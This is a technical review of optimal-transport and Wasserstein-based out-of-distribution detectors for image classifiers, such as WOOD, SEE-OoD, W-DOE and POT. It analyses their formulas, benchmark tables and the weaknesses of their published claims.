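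The perturbation $p$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\kappa(x;w+\lambda p)-\gamma\lVert h(x;w)-h(x;w+\lambda p)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $h$ is the vector of features. One perturbation serves all outliers, because a separate search for each would be too slow. After a short warm-up, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 familiar images and 256 outliers.
2. Compute the gradient of the expression above with respect to $p$.
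3. Replace $p$ by 40% of its old value plus 60% of this gradient.
4. Draw the strength $\lambda$ at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.
5. Update the weights using the ordinary loss on the familiar images and the outlier exposure loss, computed with weights $w+\lambda p$, on the outliers.

The radius $\rho$ does not appear in these steps. The penalty $\gamma$ stays at 4 for the CIFAR experiments, and $\lambda$ varies by a factor of a thousand from step to step, so nothing fixes how far the outliers move. W-DOE's theorem has the same distance term as DAL's and requires the worst distribution in the whole ball, but a single shared change to the weights can reach only some of those distributions.

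Wang, Han and colleagues illustrate the radius with one-dimensional Gaussians of standard deviation 0.5. The familiar data are centred at −2.5, the real outliers at 0.5 and the observed outliers at 3.5. A boundary halfway between the familiar data and the observed outliers lies at 0.5 and misses half of the real outliers. Wang and colleagues assume that training with radius $\rho$ moves the boundary by $\rho$ towards the familiar data, which reduces the share of missed outliers to about 27% at $\rho=0.3$, 12% at 0.6 and 4% at 0.9. But if every observed outlier moves by $\rho$, the halfway point moves by only $\rho/2$, and at $\rho=0.9$ the detector would still miss about 18%.

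### How much the Wasserstein term adds

The paper reports that W-DOE lowers the average FPR95 of outlier exposure by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10, 20.3 on CIFAR-100 and 24.6 on ImageNet. A comparison over five random seeds is more informative because it uses the same score, the largest logit, for every method. It includes DOE, the earlier version of W-DOE without the distance penalty. The figures are mean FPR95 and standard deviation, in percent:

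| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 6.0 ± 0.1 | 35.2 ± 0.3 |
| DOE | 5.6 ± 0.3 | 26.5 ± 1.0 |
| W-DOE | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 23.6 ± 0.9 |

When both methods are scored the same way, the gain over outlier exposure shrinks to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 on CIFAR-100. DOE had already achieved most of the CIFAR-100 gain. The distance penalty adds 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100, which is large compared with the variation between seeds. According to the paper, the penalty also makes training much more stable, but the standard deviations hardly change.

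These results used TinyImageNet as the source of outliers, so they are not comparable with DAL's figures above. In the W-DOE paper's own plots, W-DOE does better than DAL.

Another experiment mixed familiar images into the outlier set. With 10% familiar images, W-DOE had an FPR95 of 30.8%, compared with 40.5% for outlier exposure. With 50%, W-DOE did worse than outlier exposure, at 60.9% compared with 56.5%. This makes sense because a familiar image among the outliers gets a confident prediction, and a search for the worst case concentrates on confident predictions. These results are labelled CIFAR-10 in the paper but are probably for CIFAR-100, because outlier exposure had an FPR95 of only 6.0% on CIFAR-10 with clean outliers, and the results labelled CIFAR-100 start at 9.1%. The experiment also includes a method called "WOOD", which is unrelated to the Wasserstein detector with the same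 name.

### A ball around the familiar data

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, use a ball to justify a way of generating outliers from familiar data alone. For a candidate feature vector $z$ and familiar features $z_1,\dots,z_n$, they compute

$$E(z)=-\varepsilon\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-d(z,z_i)/\varepsilon},$$

a smoothed measure of how costly it is to reach $z$ from the familiar data. Their algorithm starts from the familiar features with the highest $E$ and adds Gaussian noise. It keeps candidates that have a high $E$ but still point in roughly the direction of their class, and turns the best one into an image or a time series.

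Sun and Liu show that $E$ appears in the dual of a worst-case problem over a Sinkhorn ball, which uses a smoothed transport cost. They acknowledge that their algorithm does not solve that problem. The connection is also weaker than it seems, because the dual averages $E$ over familiar points, and that average does not depend on which outlier the algorithm picks. When the training features serve as the reference distribution, the smoothing makes the cost infinite for any distribution with mass outside those features, so the ball contains only reweighted familiar data and no outliers.

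### When real outliers are far from the observed ones

DAL's ball explicitly limits how far outliers can move on average, while SEE-OoD's generator has no such limit. Because DAL limits only the average, 1% of the outliers can move 100 times the radius if the other 99% stay in place. DAL searches for inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, whereas SEE-OoD's generator searches for inputs that already have high scores.

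If every real outlier lies 100 units from the observed ones, a ball of radius 10 leaves at least 90 of those units uncovered. The guarantee then adds at least $90\alpha L$ to the loss, so the guarantee is useless unless $L$ is tiny. Enlarging the ball doesn't solve this, because DAL's training collapsed at a radius of 100.

Whether the detector rejects the real outliers depends on their direction as much as their distance. In W-DOE's simulation, they lie between the familiar data and the observed outliers, which is where the boundary moves. If the real outliers were centred at −5.5, on the other side of the familiar data, the detector would accept nearly all of them at any radius that still let it accept the familiar data.

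A generator could produce samples at −5.5, and training on them could teach the classifier to reject that region. But nothing in SEE-OoD's objective leads the generator there, so it would get there only by chance, before training settles.

The problem has appeared in experiments with ordinary outlier exposure. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using small photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most OOD datasets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from photographs. The training also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose images had changed in style or quality. A method that spreads uncertainty farther from the observed outliers could make this loss of accuracy worse, and neither DAL's nor W-DOE's main experiments test for it.

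## Transport costs computed at test time

Retraining a classifier on outliers takes time and can reduce its accuracy. Some detectors instead leave the trained network unchanged and solve a transport problem at test time. They typically compare a batch of inputs with the familiar data and divide the total transport cost among the inputs, so an input's score can depend on the rest of its batch.

An early example, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport* (2024), transports mass between training samples and test inputs and scores each input by an entropy computed from the transport plan. In *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Ke, Chen and colleagues make the transport problem smaller by replacing the training samples with one point per class. They presented this method, POT, at IJCAI in 2025.

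### Each input's share of the cost

POT works with the features from the network's second-to-last layer. The prototype $\eta_c$ of class $c$ is the average feature vector of that class's training images, and its weight $p_c$ is the class's share of the training set. A batch of $m$ inputs has features $z_1,\dots,z_m$, each with weight $1/m$. The transport problem is

$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\sum_{c,j}\gamma_{cj}\lVert\eta_c-z_j\rVert\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j\gamma_{cj}=p_c,\ \ \sum_c\gamma_{cj}=\frac1m,$$

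and the score of input $j$ is its share of the total cost:

$$T_j=\sum_c\gamma_{cj}\lVert\eta_c-z_j\rVert.$$

Ke and colleagues rejected the simpler option of a random sample of training images because the sample could miss a class, and that class's test images would then have high transport costs.

Unlike WOOD's one-hot targets, the prototypes allow many transport plans, so POT needs a solver. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds a smoothed plan of the form $\gamma_{cj}=a_c\,e^{-\lVert\eta_c-z_j\rVert/\lambda}\,b_j$ by adjusting $a$ and $b$ in turn until the plan's row and column sums match the required values. The printed smoothing term has the wrong sign, but the algorithm is correct. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of classes times the number of inputs.

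The constraints force every prototype to send out all its mass, even if its class is missing from the batch. Suppose there are two equally common classes with a single feature, and their prototypes lie at 0 and 10:

| Batch | Score of the input at 1 | Score of the other input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 14 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Half the mass in the last batch has to come from the distant prototype, so two ordinary members of the first class score higher than the outlier at 14 in the batch above.

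With many classes, inputs in every batch must receive some of their mass from other classes' prototypes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, so each prototype holds about a thousandth of the mass, while each input in a batch of 512 must receive 1/512. At most about 51% of an image's mass can therefore come from its own class's prototype, and in a batch of 32 the limit is about 3%.

### Virtual outliers made from the batch average

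Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints can hide outliers when familiar inputs are sparse, because some prototypes then have to send their mass to OOD inputs. They also expected $T_j$ to miss outliers close to the familiar data. So they add a virtual outlier for each class:

$$\eta_c^*=\eta_c+\omega(M-\eta_c),\qquad\omega>1,$$

where $M$ is the average feature vector of the batch. If the batch contains OOD inputs, $M$ lies between the average of the familiar inputs and the average of the OOD inputs, so continuing past it should lead towards the outliers. No generator or training is involved. Geometrically, the virtual outliers are the prototypes reflected through $M$ and scaled by $\omega-1$.

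A second transport problem, between the virtual outliers and the batch, gives each input a cost $T_j^*$. The final score is $T_j-T_j^*$, which is high for inputs far from the prototypes and close to the virtual outliers.

In the published ablation, the virtual outliers lowered the FPR95 from 9.06% to 0.89% with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and from 34.48% to 0.67% with ImageNet-1K. The final rates are far below POT's averages and close to its results on the easiest datasets, so the ablation appears to cover one easy dataset per benchmark. It gives no figures for near-OOD images, which the virtual outliers were meant to help detect.

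### Benchmark results

The main experiments used batches of 512. The table compares POT's average AUROC, in percent, with that of the best of 21 other detectors that leave the classifier unchanged:

| Familiar data and network | OOD data | POT | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | far | 96.7 | 95.1 (DDE) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | near | 86.5 | 81.3 (GEN) |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | far | 96.8 | 93.1 (NAC-UE) |
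| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | near | 84.0 | 80.0 (RMDS) |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | far | 96.2 | 95.8 (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | near | 80.8 | 78.2 (ASH) |

On CIFAR-100, POT's FPR95 was 14.4% for far-OOD images, compared with 23.2% for DDE, and 44.3% for near-OOD images, compared with 54.2% for GEN. It is unclear which of the two meanings of FPR95 applies here. Ke and colleagues define it as the share of OOD inputs accepted, but they took most of the competing results from the OpenOOD code, and Zhang and colleagues define it differently.

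POT also works without training data if the final layer's weights for each class serve as that class's prototype. On CIFAR-100, this version had an AUROC of 94.3% on far-OOD images and 84.8% on near-OOD images. POT was less sensitive than competing methods to how the classifier had been trained. With three other training schemes for the ResNet-50, POT's FPR95 stayed between 19.6% and 22.7%, while ASH's rose from 19.7% to at least 57%.

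The comparison gives POT an advantage, because most competing methods score each image alone. DDE is an exception, since it estimates a divergence between the test inputs and the familiar data. POT's settings $\lambda$ and $\omega$ were also chosen using validation outliers. These images were separate from the test images, but they came from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O, which are also used for testing.

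### Small batches and rare outliers

In a batch of one, the transport plan has no freedom: the input receives $p_c$ from every prototype. The batch average $M$ is then the input itself, so the distance from each virtual outlier is $\omega-1$ times the distance from its prototype. The score becomes

$$T-T^*=(2-\omega)\,T,\qquad T=\sum_c p_c\lVert\eta_c-z\rVert.$$

For $\omega$ below 2, this score ranks inputs by their average distance to all prototypes. At $\omega=2$ every input scores zero, and above 2 the ranking reverses. Average distance is also a poor score. With prototypes at 0 and 10, inputs at 0 and 5 both have an average distance of 5, although the first is a perfect example of its class and the second belongs to neither class.

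Using the ViT, Ke and colleagues report an average AUROC of 96.78% with batches of 512 and 93.18% with batches of 32. They point out that the result with batches of 32 still beats NAC-UE, but the lead is only 0.05 points.

The share of outliers in the batch may matter even more. A simplified version of the score shows why. This is an original derivation and does not appear in the paper. Suppose the smoothing is so strong that every prototype spreads its mass evenly over the batch, and let the cost be the squared distance. Then

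$$T_j-T_j^*=\frac{2\omega}{m}\,z_j\cdot(M-\bar\eta)+\text{constant},$$

where $\bar\eta$ is the average training feature and the constant is the same for the whole batch. The score measures how far an input lies in the direction from the training average to the batch average. If many inputs come from the same OOD dataset, that direction points towards them. The batch thus reveals where its outliers are, although none of them has a label.

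If outliers are rare, sampling noise determines the direction instead. Suppose the features have 512 dimensions, familiar inputs and outliers each have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and their means are 5 apart. With batches of 512, changing only the share of outliers lowers this simplified score's AUROC from about 99.9% when half the inputs are outliers to 94% when a tenth are and 57% when 1% are.

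The published tests mix the familiar images with one OOD dataset at a time and divide the mixture into random batches, so the share of outliers depends on the size of the dataset. The ResNet-50 results are consistent with POT working better when that share is larger. On SSB-hard, a large near-OOD dataset, POT reached 83.4%, ten points above the next best detector. On the much smaller NINCO it reached 78.1%, below even the maximum softmax at 80.0%. But the datasets differ in other ways too, and Ke and colleagues did not vary the share of outliers on its own.

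*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) tested methods that adjust a classifier during use, with 25%, 50% and 75% OOD inputs per batch. Performance depended strongly on the share of OOD inputs.

Setting the threshold is also difficult. If a detector scores images one at a time, a user can set its threshold using only familiar images. POT's evaluation, however, scored familiar images in batches that also contained outliers. A threshold set on purely familiar batches may accept much more or much less than 95% of familiar images when the batches include outliers. Changing the batch size also changes the scale of the scores, because each input has weight $1/m$.

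Even published results become hard to compare. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines ECOD, an outlier detector whose standard implementation recomputes its statistics for each batch. Changing the batch size shifted ECOD's average precision by only 0.007, but the direction was inconsistent, so no simple correction is possible. The paper concludes that an ECOD result is incomplete without a description of the batch.

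### OTOD and its closed forms

Gao, He and Pu (2025), in *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function*, avoid the batch problem by scoring each input alone. Their detector, OTOD, takes the input's features, logits and softmax probabilities, and rescales each vector to length 1. The probabilities come from a softmax with its logits divided by a temperature, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for CIFAR-100. For each rescaled vector $v$, OTOD computes

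$$s(v)=-\min\big[W_1(v,u),\,W_1(v,0)\big],$$

where $u$ is "a mean vector" and 0 is the zero vector. The final score is the average of the three values, and a higher score means a more familiar input.

The zero vector has no mass, so $v$ cannot be a probability distribution over positions, as it is in WOOD. The formula makes sense if the $d$ entries of $v$ are instead $d$ sample points on a line. For such samples, *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) computes the Wasserstein distance by sorting both sets. If all entries of the target equal the same number $c$, even sorting is unnecessary, because only one plan exists:

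$$W_1(v,0)=\frac1d\sum_k|v_k|,\qquad W_1(v,c)=\frac1d\sum_k|v_k-c|.$$

OTOD's transport terms reduce to closed forms if $u$ is a constant vector. This is the natural reading of $u$, since the method uses no familiar data from which to compute any other mean. Rearranging the entries of $v$ then leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on which features are active. This seems to conflict with the paper's aim of capturing geometric cues in the network's features.

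For the probabilities $p$, the distance to the zero vector is

$$W_1\Big(\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert},0\Big)=\frac{1}{K\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{1}{K\sqrt{1-S_{\text{dyn}}}},$$

where $S_{\text{dyn}}$ is WOOD's dynamic score, computed here after temperature scaling. This term therefore ranks inputs exactly as the dynamic score does.

The other term depends on $c$. If $c$ is the average of the input's own entries, a uniform softmax output has a distance of zero and is scored as maximally familiar, while a fully confident output with ten classes has a distance of 0.1. A fixed value such as $c=1/K$ avoids this reversal, but the published formula does not specify which to use.

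The averages over six OOD datasets, in percent, are:

| Familiar data and network | Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | OTOD | 34.5 | 90.4 |
| | Maximum softmax | 38.7 | 89.9 |
| | GEN | 41.7 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | OTOD | 31.9 | 91.5 |
| | Maximum softmax | 37.7 | 91.1 |
| | GEN | 44.4 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | OTOD | 55.1 | 80.0 |
| | Maximum softmax | 57.4 | 78.6 |
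| | GEN | 56.5 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | OTOD | 55.5 | 81.1 |
| | Maximum softmax | 55.7 | 80.0 |
| | GEN | 55.0 | 81.2 |

Gao, He and Pu stress that OTOD improves on GEN's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 7.2 and 12.5 points. The gains over the maximum softmax, a stronger baseline there, are 4.2 and 5.7 points. OTOD and GEN have nearly the same AUROC everywhere.

On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18, the features alone gave an AUROC of 74.5%. Adding the logits raised it to 78.0%, and adding the probabilities raised it to 80.0%. The probabilities were not tried alone, so the benefit of combining all three is uncertain, especially since the plain maximum softmax reached 78.6%.

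The paper's theorem gives an *upper* bound on the difference between the mean scores of familiar and OOD inputs. The bound limits how well the score can separate the two groups but does not guarantee any separation, so Gao, He and Pu's conclusion that OTOD can detect pronounced shifts does not follow.

### Text labels in place of prototypes

*OT-DETECTOR* (2025) applies batch transport to CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same feature space. It uses class names instead of prototypes, so it needs no training images. Its score combines an image's share of the transport cost with the largest mass the image exchanges with any one label. Before scoring an image, it takes 256 random crops and merges up to 20 of those that CLIP labels most clearly.

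With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data, the method's average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was 23.7%, compared with 25.4% for NegLabel, the best competing method. But the weight between the two parts of the score was chosen separately for each OOD dataset. With a single weight for all four, the best average in the published sweep is 24.8%, only 0.6 points better than NegLabel. When an image is scored alone, every label must supply the same mass, so the mass part of the score is the same for all images.

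A detector can use other test inputs without being this fragile. *TINS* (2026), which learns about outliers from the test inputs it receives, had an FPR95 of 6.8% with ImageNet-1K and four OOD datasets. The result hardly changed with the order of the inputs or the batch size.

### Testing a set and judging one input

The hypothesis test of Caron and colleagues uses the batch differently: it gives one verdict for all the inputs together. Let $P_\theta$ be a model of the familiar data and $\hat Q_m$ the distribution estimated from a batch of $m$ inputs. The statistic is

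$$T_m=\sqrt m\;W_p(P_\theta,\hat Q_m),$$

where $p$ is the power to which the transport cost raises each distance. The test declares a shift when $T_m$ exceeds a critical value $\lambda$. To set $\lambda$, they repeatedly split the training data, measure the distance between the two parts and take a high percentile of the results, such as the 95th.

The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real shift. Let $Q$ be the true distribution of the batch. If $\sqrt m\,W_p(P_\theta,Q)$ is at least $\Delta$, and $\Delta$ exceeds $\lambda$, the theorem states that

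$$\text{power}\ \ge\ 1-\exp\Big(-\frac{\gamma_p\varphi'}{2}(\Delta-\lambda)^2\Big).$$

The constant $\gamma_p$ is 1 for $p<2$ and about 0.17 for $p=2$, and $\varphi'$ is close to 1 for a standard Gaussian. With these values, a margin $\Delta-\lambda$ of 3 guarantees a power of 98.9% for $p=1$ but only 54% for $p=2$. If $\sqrt m\,W_p(P_\theta,Q)$ instead shrinks to zero, the power is no higher than the false-alarm rate. If it converges to a positive constant, the power is in between.

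These guarantees depend on conditions that the theorems don't state. The proof of consistency assumes that $\sqrt m$ times the distance between $Q$ and a sample of $m$ inputs drawn from it stays bounded. This assumption generally fails in more than two dimensions, because the distance typically shrinks only like $m^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many inputs. The inequality behind the power bound also requires a minimum sample size that depends on the dimension.

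Caron and colleagues largely avoid the problem in their batch experiment by reducing the data to two factors and fitting Gaussians, for which the Wasserstein distance has a closed form. The Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences also detected large shifts well in this experiment, so the results give little reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance.

A one-dimensional example shows how different the two tasks are. Suppose the familiar data follow a standard Gaussian, and the score is the distance between their mean and the mean of the test inputs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.96 for one input and 0.196 for a batch of 100.

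| Case | Test on one OOD input | Test on the batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 inputs shifted by 0.5 | detects 7.9% | detects 99.9% |
| One input shifted by 5 | detects 99.9% | detects 7.9% |

A batch test can detect a shift too small to see in any single input, but it can miss one extreme outlier among familiar inputs. When it flags a batch, it does not identify which inputs are responsible.

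POT uses the batch to locate the outliers and then scores each input. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) suggests that a batch could also provide a reliable estimate of the share of OOD inputs. POT could use that estimate to give the virtual outliers less weight when outliers are rare.

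## How the methods compare

The measured results for WOOD and SEE-OoD come from the papers that introduced them. Both detectors rejected nearly every outlier in many of their tests. But all the images were small, and in most tests the training outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers.

### WOOD on five pairs of datasets

Wang and colleagues took their familiar and OOD images from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, SVHN and TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes that they shrank or cropped to 32 by 32 pixels. Their baselines were ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of those features. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that each detector accepted at 95% TNR:

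| Familiar data | OOD data | ODIN | Mahalanobis | WOOD, binary | WOOD, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 87.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 78.09 | 16.53 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 15.91 | 18.70 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 4.30 | 17.24 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 13.40 | 48.78 | 0 | 0.03 |

The zeros stand for rates printed as "< 0.000001". A test on 10,000 images cannot establish a rate that low, because a detector that catches all of them could still have a true miss rate of 0.03%.

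WOOD improves both the FNR and the AUROC in all but two of the cases in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that it does so in every case. The Mahalanobis detector matched WOOD when MNIST was the in-distribution data. With resized TinyImageNet, binary WOOD accepted far fewer outliers than ODIN at 95% TNR, but its AUROC was slightly lower (98.8% against 99.1%), so ODIN must catch more outliers at some other TNR. This could happen if a small group of outliers receives near-certain predictions, which WOOD's loss barely corrects.

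The two cost matrices gave similar results. The binary version missed about 13 of the 26,032 house-number images and the dynamic version about 120, but on resized TinyImageNet the binary version missed 95 images and the dynamic version 69. Wang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so these differences are not a reason to prefer either matrix.

The training outliers almost certainly came from the same dataset as the test outliers. Wang and colleagues' published command for running an experiment takes one familiar dataset and one OOD dataset, with no option to test on a different OOD dataset. A classifier tested on house numbers would therefore have trained on other house numbers. This breaks Zhang and colleagues' rule that training and test outliers share no categories.

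TinyImageNet includes several breeds of dog and cat, and CIFAR-10 has a class for each animal. If OOD means "shows an unfamiliar class", a good detector should accept many of the dog and cat images. Binary WOOD rejected every cropped TinyImageNet image, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the dataset, perhaps by its framing or sharpness.

The baselines ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector leave the classifier unchanged, so the experiment mainly compares a network trained on outliers with networks that were not. Outlier exposure would have been a more informative baseline, and it was already three years old and discussed in Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work. Without that comparison, the results show that training on outliers from the test dataset helps a great deal, but they do not show that the Wasserstein score is a better training signal than the alternatives. Wang and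 colleagues also state that WOOD keeps its classification accuracy, but they give no accuracy figures.

### Harder tests for SEE-OoD

Song and colleagues kept two of these pairs, MNIST with FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and added tests in which the familiar and OOD images are different classes of one dataset:

| Dataset | Familiar classes | OOD classes | Familiar test images | OOD test images |
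|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digits 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 | digits 1, 7 | 4,983 | 2,163 |
| FashionMNIST | eight kinds of clothes and shoes | bags, ankle boots | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| SVHN | digits 0 to 7 | digits 8, 9 | 22,777 | 3,255 |

When the in-distribution images and the outliers come from the same dataset, a detector cannot succeed by recognising where a picture came from. Such tests also resemble a plausible use, which is finding new kinds of defects in a factory. A new defect will probably look much like the known ones, since the same camera photographs the same product.

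Song and colleagues increased the number of training outliers in steps from 4 to 4,096 per class. In one series of tests, these outliers covered every OOD class. In the other, the detector trained on only one of the two OOD classes, bags for FashionMNIST and eights for SVHN, and was then tested on both. They trained WOOD and SEE-OoD three times at each sample size but give a single figure for each of the other methods. All methods used a DenseNet of the same size.

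The strongest competitor was energy fine-tuning. Unlike WOOD and SEE-OoD, it starts with a network that already classifies well and continues training it on familiar images and outliers. This training penalizes familiar images whose energy is above −25 and outliers whose energy is below −7.

Three of the five tests were too easy to show much difference between the methods. In the test within MNIST, the plain energy score rejected 99.1% of the outliers without training on any. With MNIST as the in-distribution data and FashionMNIST as OOD, both WOOD and SEE-OoD rejected every outlier after training on four per class. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, also after training on four outliers per class, SEE-OoD rejected 99.1%, energy fine-tuning 98.7% and WOOD 95.8%. Most of the evidence for SEE-OoD therefore comes from the tests within FashionMNIST and SVHN.

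The next table gives the TPR, in percent, at 95% TNR for those tests. The plain energy score used no training outliers, so its result doesn't depend on their number.

| Test | Training outliers per observed class | Plain energy | Energy fine-tuning | WOOD | SEE-OoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, both OOD classes observed | 4 | 65.25 | 75.34 | 72.33 | 79.37 |
| | 8 | 65.25 | 84.80 | 78.25 | 99.85 |
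| | 4,096 | 65.25 | 98.58 | 99.47 | 100.0 |
| SVHN, both OOD classes observed | 4 | 72.72 | 81.54 | 59.91 | 59.01 |
| | 8 | 72.72 | 81.87 | 69.20 | 95.45 |
| | 4,096 | 72.72 | 97.60 | 98.10 | 100.0 |
| FashionMNIST, only bags observed | 4 | 65.25 | 69.40 | 50.07 | 48.28 |
| | 8 | 65.25 | 70.08 | 52.08 | 71.27 |
| | 4,096 | 65.25 | 70.32 | 66.15 | 99.18 |
| SVHN, only eights observed | 4 | 72.72 | 75.79 | 52.04 | 46.35 |
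| | 8 | 72.72 | 79.82 | 57.09 | 42.68 |
| | 4,096 | 72.72 | 91.24 | 88.13 | 100.0 |

The methods that generate outliers without seeing real ones did worse than plain energy in both datasets. VOS rejected 59.5% of the outliers in FashionMNIST and 65.9% in SVHN, and the GAN of Lee and colleagues rejected 41.8% and 34.4%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the GAN method did not converge, and Song and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch in capacity between the GAN and the DenseNet.

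### Four outliers or eight

With eight outliers from each class, SEE-OoD performed far better than the other methods. On SVHN it rejected 95.5% of the outliers, about as many as WOOD did with 512 per class. Its advantage grew at stricter thresholds. At 99% TNR, SEE-OoD rejected 75.6%, compared with 54.4% for energy fine-tuning and 39.0% for WOOD.

With only four images of each new digit, eight in total, the lead on SVHN disappeared. SEE-OoD and WOOD both rejected about 59–60%, well below energy fine-tuning and also below the plain energy score, which doesn't use those images at all.

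The runs also varied a lot at this size. Song and colleagues report a mean absolute deviation of 6.6 points for SEE-OoD on SVHN with four outliers per class. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so one of the three runs must have been 9.8 points from the average. The 0.9-point difference between WOOD and SEE-OoD is too small to be meaningful given this variation. At eight per class, the mean absolute deviations were 1.5 points for SEE-OoD and 3.4 for WOOD, much too small to explain a 26-point lead.

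Larger samples did not always make training reliable. On the MNIST digits, SEE-OoD rejected every outlier at each sample size from 4 to 256 per class, but at 512 its average rejection rate fell to 99.2%, with a mean absolute deviation of 1.0. These figures are consistent with two perfect runs and one that rejected only 97.7%. The drop is small, but a user who trains the detector only once would not know whether they had the weaker run.

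Some of Song and colleagues' claims about SEE-OoD are stronger than their tables support. They write that it achieves "perfect separation" on FashionMNIST with eight outliers per class. The table shows 99.85%, or nine misses in 6,000 decisions over three runs, and 98.33% at 99% TNR. They also write that WOOD and energy fine-tuning cannot match this even with 8,192 outliers per class. The tables stop at 4,096 per class, where WOOD reached 99.47%, and FashionMNIST has only 6,000 training images per class, so 8,192 is probably the total for both classes.

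### An outlier class missing from training

The tests with an unobserved class come closest to measuring whether SEE-OoD's generator explores beyond the observed outliers, as it is meant to. If it does, SEE-OoD should reject ankle boots after training with bags as the outliers.

WOOD hardly generalised from bags to boots. When trained with 4,096 bags as outliers, it rejected 66.2% of the test outliers. Half of these were bags and half were boots, so if WOOD rejected all the bags, it rejected only 32% of the boots. By the same calculation, energy fine-tuning rejected 41% of the boots and SEE-OoD 98%. WOOD's best result at any sample size was 68.0%, slightly below the 68.6% that ODIN reached without retraining the classifier. This is consistent with WOOD learning to recognise the observed outliers and little else.

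Training on eights carried over better to unseen nines on SVHN, where the two digits may share many features. Energy fine-tuning levelled off at about 91%. WOOD was still rising slowly when it reached 88.1% with 4,096 eights in Song and colleagues' table, although they write that it stopped improving at about 85%. SEE-OoD rejected all the eights and nines in all three runs once it had 512 eights.

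With only four or eight images of the digit 8 as examples, SEE-OoD rejected fewer outliers than WOOD and only a little over half as many as energy fine-tuning. With 16, it rejected 84.6%, compared with 81.6% for energy fine-tuning and 64.1% for WOOD. Even with more examples, its results at strict thresholds varied widely between runs. With 32 images of bags on FashionMNIST, its average TPR at 99% TNR over three runs was 86.8%, with a mean absolute deviation of 9.7 points, so one run was 14.5 points from the average.

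SEE-OoD's results with many examples are remarkably good, perhaps too good. On SVHN, a WOOD classifier trained on 4,096 eights and 4,096 nines still missed 1.9% of the outliers, which were also eights and nines. SEE-OoD missed none, even though it had trained on only 512 eights and no nines. At 99% TNR, WOOD missed 4.4% and SEE-OoD again missed none.

The theory does not predict this result, because its optimum leaves the scores of an unseen class undetermined. The generator's weak signal may have changed the whole classifier during training. Choosing networks by their test results could also produce such figures, and Song and colleagues describe no validation set for SEE-OoD that would rule this out. A result this strong should be independently replicated before anyone relies on it.

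The tests also used only one choice of missing class per dataset, so they don't show whether SEE-OoD would reject bags after training on ankle boots, or eights after training on nines. Generalising to boots may be easier or harder than generalising to bags, since sandals and sneakers are among the familiar classes.

### Other differences between WOOD and SEE-OoD

A generator was not the only thing that SEE-OoD had and WOOD lacked. Song and colleagues took WOOD's settings from its original paper, where outliers were plentiful, and chose SEE-OoD's settings themselves:

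| | WOOD | SEE-OoD |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the familiar data | 100 | 16 |
| Familiar images per training step | 50 | 64, or 50 with scarce outliers |
| Observed outliers per step | 10 | up to 32, or 10 with scarce outliers |
| Generated images per step | none | 64, or 50 with scarce outliers |
| First momentum setting of the Adam optimiser | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The number of passes could matter a great deal. The SVHN test has 63,353 familiar training images, so at 50 per step, one pass takes about 1,267 steps. Eight outliers per class make 16 in total, and each step uses 10 of them. The WOOD classifier trains on each outlier about 79,000 times over 100 passes, compared with about 12,700 times for SEE-OoD's discriminator.

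Training a network on the same 16 images six times as often gives it more opportunity to memorise them, which is the problem the generator is supposed to solve. Some of SEE-OoD's advantage may therefore come from training for fewer passes. Training WOOD for 16 passes with SEE-OoD's optimiser and batch sizes would test this. Song and colleagues do not report such a test, though it requires no new method and would take less time than the published WOOD runs.

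They also leave out a comparison with simple data augmentation, which they considered inadequate. But adding thousands of shifted, slightly rotated or blended copies to a set of eight pictures could still produce a much better detector. If augmentation raised WOOD's 69.2% on SVHN to 90%, the case for a second network would be much weaker.

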